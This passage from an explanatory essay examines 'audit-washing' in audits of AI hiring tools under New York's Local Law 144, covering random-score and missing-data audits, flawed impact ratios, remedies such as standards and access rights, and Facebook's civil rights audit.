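The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* warns that a poor audit can be worse than useless because it gives false assurance. The term "audit-washing" is modelled on "greenwashing", in which a company gains a reputation for protecting the environment through trivial measures. One example is a privacy assessment Google submitted to an American regulator, which suggested perfect compliance even though courts had ruled against Google in several cases during the same period. Some of those cases suggested that it had broken wiretapping law.

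Among the New York audits, Gerchick and colleagues found one that relied entirely on test data and marked every result green, for "clear". A vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but the public version omitted the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" its standards although most applicants' demographic data was missing, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed a tool on anything.

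This criticism is weaker when applied to the law as a whole. About half the published audits contained a ratio below 0.8, so many employers disclosed unflattering figures. Researchers could expose the random scores and missing data only because the law required employers to publish audits. The audits have probably not falsely reassured many applicants, since most of the trained students could not find one in half an hour. Regulators and companies that buy hiring software are more likely to read the audits, and so more likely to be misled.

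The German Marshall Fund's remedy is for audit rules to settle who conducts an audit, what it covers, why it takes place and how. That includes the auditor's qualifications and access to data, and a clear standard for the work. The New York evidence gives some idea of how much published standards and access rights could achieve:

| Failure | Would a published standard help? | Would a right of access help? |
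|---|---|---|
| An audit uses random scores | Yes, by prohibiting them | Yes, if real data exists |
| A vendor withholds data | Only a little | Yes, if the right binds the vendor |
| An employer wrongly declares its tool exempt | Yes, with a clearer definition | Yes, if a regulator can inspect employers that have no audit |
| An employer keeps a bad audit private | Only if it requires filing with a regulator | Only if outsiders can obtain the report |
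| A regulator overlooks faults in published audits | Only if its staff apply it | No |
| A company ignores the findings | No | No |

Even a simple standard needs enforcement. The city defines the impact ratio by comparing each group with the one that has the highest rate, so no ratio should exceed 1. Gerchick and colleagues found ratios above 1 in 54% of the audits, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. They recommend that employers submit each audit to the enforcing agency, which would publish them all in one place, in a standard format, and keep old versions. This would expose such errors quickly and prevent employers from silently replacing a result, but it would not identify employers that wrongly claim to be exempt.

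A company can also decline to act on a good audit. In 2018, under pressure from Congress and civil rights groups, Facebook hired Laura Murphy, who had previously worked for the American Civil Liberties Union, to lead an audit of its effects on civil rights. The final report, published in 2020, was highly critical, and the German Marshall Fund accepts that the auditors were independent. But Facebook had no obligation to act on it, just as Local Law 144 does not oblige an employer to act on a low impact ratio. Facebook's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, said the company would not make every change the auditors had called for. The audit did not give false assurance about Facebook's conduct, though commissioning it may have made the company look more willing to change than it was.
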